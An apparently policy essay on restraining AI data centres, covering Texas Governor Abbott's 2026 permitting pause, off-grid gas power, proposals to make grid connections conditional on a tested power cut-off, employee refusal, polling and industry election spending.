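On 3 August Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's grid and halted further approvals until it was finished. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 GW of new requests, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The law firm Linklaters notes in *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* that the order did not affect data centres already operating.

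A site with its own gas plant doesn't need the grid, so on 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-centre projects. But two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the following weeks, according to Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds*. Some construction permits had cleared an automated filing system that was still running. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and made developers apply on paper.

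Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it the day after the election. She won on 3 November. Ten days later, Mesa reports, Abbott's office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permitting had resumed by 16 November after a pause of eight weeks. The grid operator was not due to publish its findings until 10 December.

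One of the first approvals was an air permit for 35 gas turbines, totalling about 750 MW, to power a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX plans in the Rio Grande Valley. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and can replace Abbott's orders with her own. But she has said her moratorium would apply to "any new permits", so SpaceX would presumably keep this one.

Governor Abbott stopped most new approvals in the biggest market with two letters, faster than any legislature could have acted. But this kind of restraint is unreliable, because a governor can end the pause just as quickly after the election.

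### Projects that move, or bring their own power

A developer that meets local opposition can move its project elsewhere. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours a national moratorium, describes a project that moved from Memphis, Tennessee, to Mississippi after meeting opposition, and still affects the air in Memphis. The institute wants Congress to act because no single town can prevent this. But federal law could also weaken local control. Federal land is generally exempt from local zoning, and the Trump administration plans to ask Congress for a law that would override some state rules on permits for AI data centres.

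Developers can also stay where they are and avoid the grid. SemiAnalysis' *US grid constraints* forecasts that on-site power will supply well over half of new American data centres from 2028. The largest such project with permits is probably GW Ranch in West Texas, with 7.65 GW of private gas, solar and storage, according to Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S*. Developers are leaving the grid mainly because it can't grow fast enough, but regulation contributes too. An article from the American College of Environmental Lawyers argues that Texas's efforts to protect other customers and control large users have driven developers off the grid. Once they leave, the main regulatory control left is an environmental permit, which was designed for another purpose.

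That permit can be easy to get. The Texas Tribune reports that a company applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators, totalling 519 MW, at a data centre outside San Antonio, and the state approved them 22 days later. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene started with a minor permit of the type that dry cleaners use, which involves little review, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*. The state refused every request from residents near Amarillo to challenge three air permits for another AI campus, according to Public Citizen's *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns*.

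The public has one way to act against generators that are already running. The federal Clean Air Act lets people sue a plant that operates without a required permit, after giving 60 days' notice. In June 2025 the civil-rights group NAACP gave notice that it would sue xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over gas turbines in Memphis. About two weeks later the county granted a permit for 15 of them. A successful lawsuit would have stopped only the turbines, and the chips could have kept running on grid power.

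Local opposition raises developers' costs and sometimes leads them to build elsewhere, but there is little sign that it has made any of them train fewer models. It may also make a shutdown harder. If a town keeps a data centre off its grid to protect household bills, the developer may build nearby with its own power supply, which no utility can disconnect.

### Safety conditions on a grid connection

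A state could let large data centres connect to the grid only if they meet safety conditions. The developer of a 500 MW site has to apply to the utility years before the machines are running, so the state can ask for things that would be hard to get later. It could ask who owns the chips, whether the site will train models or serve them, and which other customers would lose service in a shutdown. It could also require a lockable cut-off downstream of the generators, and proof that somebody has tested it.

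Utilities already treat some computing differently from other uses of electricity. Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for cryptocurrency mining of 50 kilowatts or more. Miners on that rate must be ready to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. If a customer asks for a connection for some other purpose and Hydro-Québec finds within five years that the customer is mining, the customer may have to pay different connection costs.

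Utilities wouldn't need to know anything about AI themselves, because they could require a certificate from a body that does before connecting a data center. An American utility usually waits for an inspector to approve the wiring before it connects a new building, and it doesn't repeat the inspection. The certifying body would first have to exist and have enough staff to keep up. Otherwise, the requirement would either become a formality or unintentionally stop new connections.

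More seriously, the condition gives developers another reason to leave the grid, unless the state extends it to gas-turbine permits, as Abbott did with his pause. Data centres already connected would be exempt unless the state also applied the condition whenever their operators asked for more power.

Most opponents of data centres are not asking for kill switches or power cut-offs. The complaints in the Local Progress guide are about water, electricity bills, pollution and tax breaks. Hinojosa wants union labour, an end to secrecy agreements and subsidies, protection for household bills, and a say for communities. Developers can meet most of these demands by spending money. Barkin and colleagues expect them to pay for grid upgrades or change their cooling and then carry on building. That would satisfy many of the neighbours without making the AI any less dangerous.

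Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting data centre construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. People who worry about AI and people who worry about their water bills can support the same legislation. A legislature already writing rules on data centres could also require a tested cut-off at little extra cost, and opponents of data centres would have no reason to object.

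### Employees who refuse

Employees could act faster than any council. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. By June Google had decided not to renew the contract, but it let the work continue until the following March, and other companies then took it over. Google also publicly promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

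Employees showed their power most clearly when they opposed a check on their company's leadership. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a duty to put its mission ahead of profit, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Their reasons included loyalty and anger at how little the board had explained. Many also owned shares that they would soon be able to sell at a high price. If a government ordered a developer to stop, the developer's employees might be as likely to resist the order as to welcome it.

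A smaller group could still disrupt training by refusing to work. A few dozen people may understand how to run the largest training runs, and a company can't replace them quickly. Serving a finished model takes much less work, and a data centre needs few staff, so the chips would keep running for some time if everyone went home. An employee who cut the power by opening the breakers without permission would probably be committing a crime.

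California's SB 53 protects certain employees at AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't give them a right to refuse work. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss somebody for refusing.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern about AI itself. In the Politico poll that Klaassen and Frazier cite, six in ten saw at least a moderate risk to humanity and half wanted a pause. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% held that view, including majorities in both parties, while only 8% said AI was developing too slowly.

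People who see "at least a moderate risk" may be thinking of a 1% chance or a 50% chance. They can also say that AI is developing too fast without giving anything up, while an actual pause might require them to. The poll questions closer to people's own lives are mostly about data centres. In March, according to Mesa, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. An NBC exit poll in November found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were thinking about their electricity bill.

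None of these results shows whether people want officials to be able to switch off a running model. The nearest evidence is from 2024, when pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047, the vetoed bill that included a shutdown requirement. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% support in August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it in less flattering terms and found 28% in favour and 46% against. If the wording can change support by 42 points, many people probably don't have a settled opinion. They would form one during an actual shutdown, while the companies spent heavily to influence it.

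### Company money and the life of a public mood

AI companies and their investors have begun spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want light regulation. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in more than that each day. But in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

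Musk spent about $224 million on Texas politics in this election cycle, according to a New York Times figure that Mesa cites. About $212 million of that supported a Republican candidate for the Senate, and Musk has many interests besides AI. His spending is therefore poor evidence of what the AI industry would pay to prevent a shutdown, but it shows how much one owner can afford.

Opponents got their way in 40 of 41 votes in local fights, where people can see the site from their homes, despite the money spent against them. Money may be more effective on a technical bill in Congress that few voters have heard of, and a shutdown power would normally become law through such a bill.

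Public support may also fall as more people come to rely on AI. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Many of them may think AI is moving too fast and still be angry if it disappears on a working day. A weekend shutdown might be popular, but a month-long one would affect people's jobs.

Germany's nuclear power stations show how quickly public opinion can stop machines that are already running. The Fukushima accident in Japan began on 11 March 2011, shortly before an important German state election. Within four days the German government ordered seven of the country's oldest reactors to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close all the rest by the end of 2022. Courts later ruled that the shutdown order for the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because the authorities hadn't given its owner a proper hearing, but the reactors there never restarted.

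By the time Germany's last three nuclear reactors closed in April 2023, after a short extension, the law requiring their closure had lost its majority support. A poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% of Germans thought the closure was wrong. Germans who think nuclear power was safe would call this a warning about making policy in a panic, and the same could happen with AI. But it also means that people who want a way to restrain AI developers need a majority only for long enough to pass a law, and don't have to keep the public worried for decades.

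Texans can press for a tested cut-off when their legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027. The governor won election while promising new rules for data centres, and 23 state senators already support ending the tax exemption. If legislators don't require a cut-off then, the next regular session won't start until January 2029, after developers expect to have built the capacity planned for 2028.
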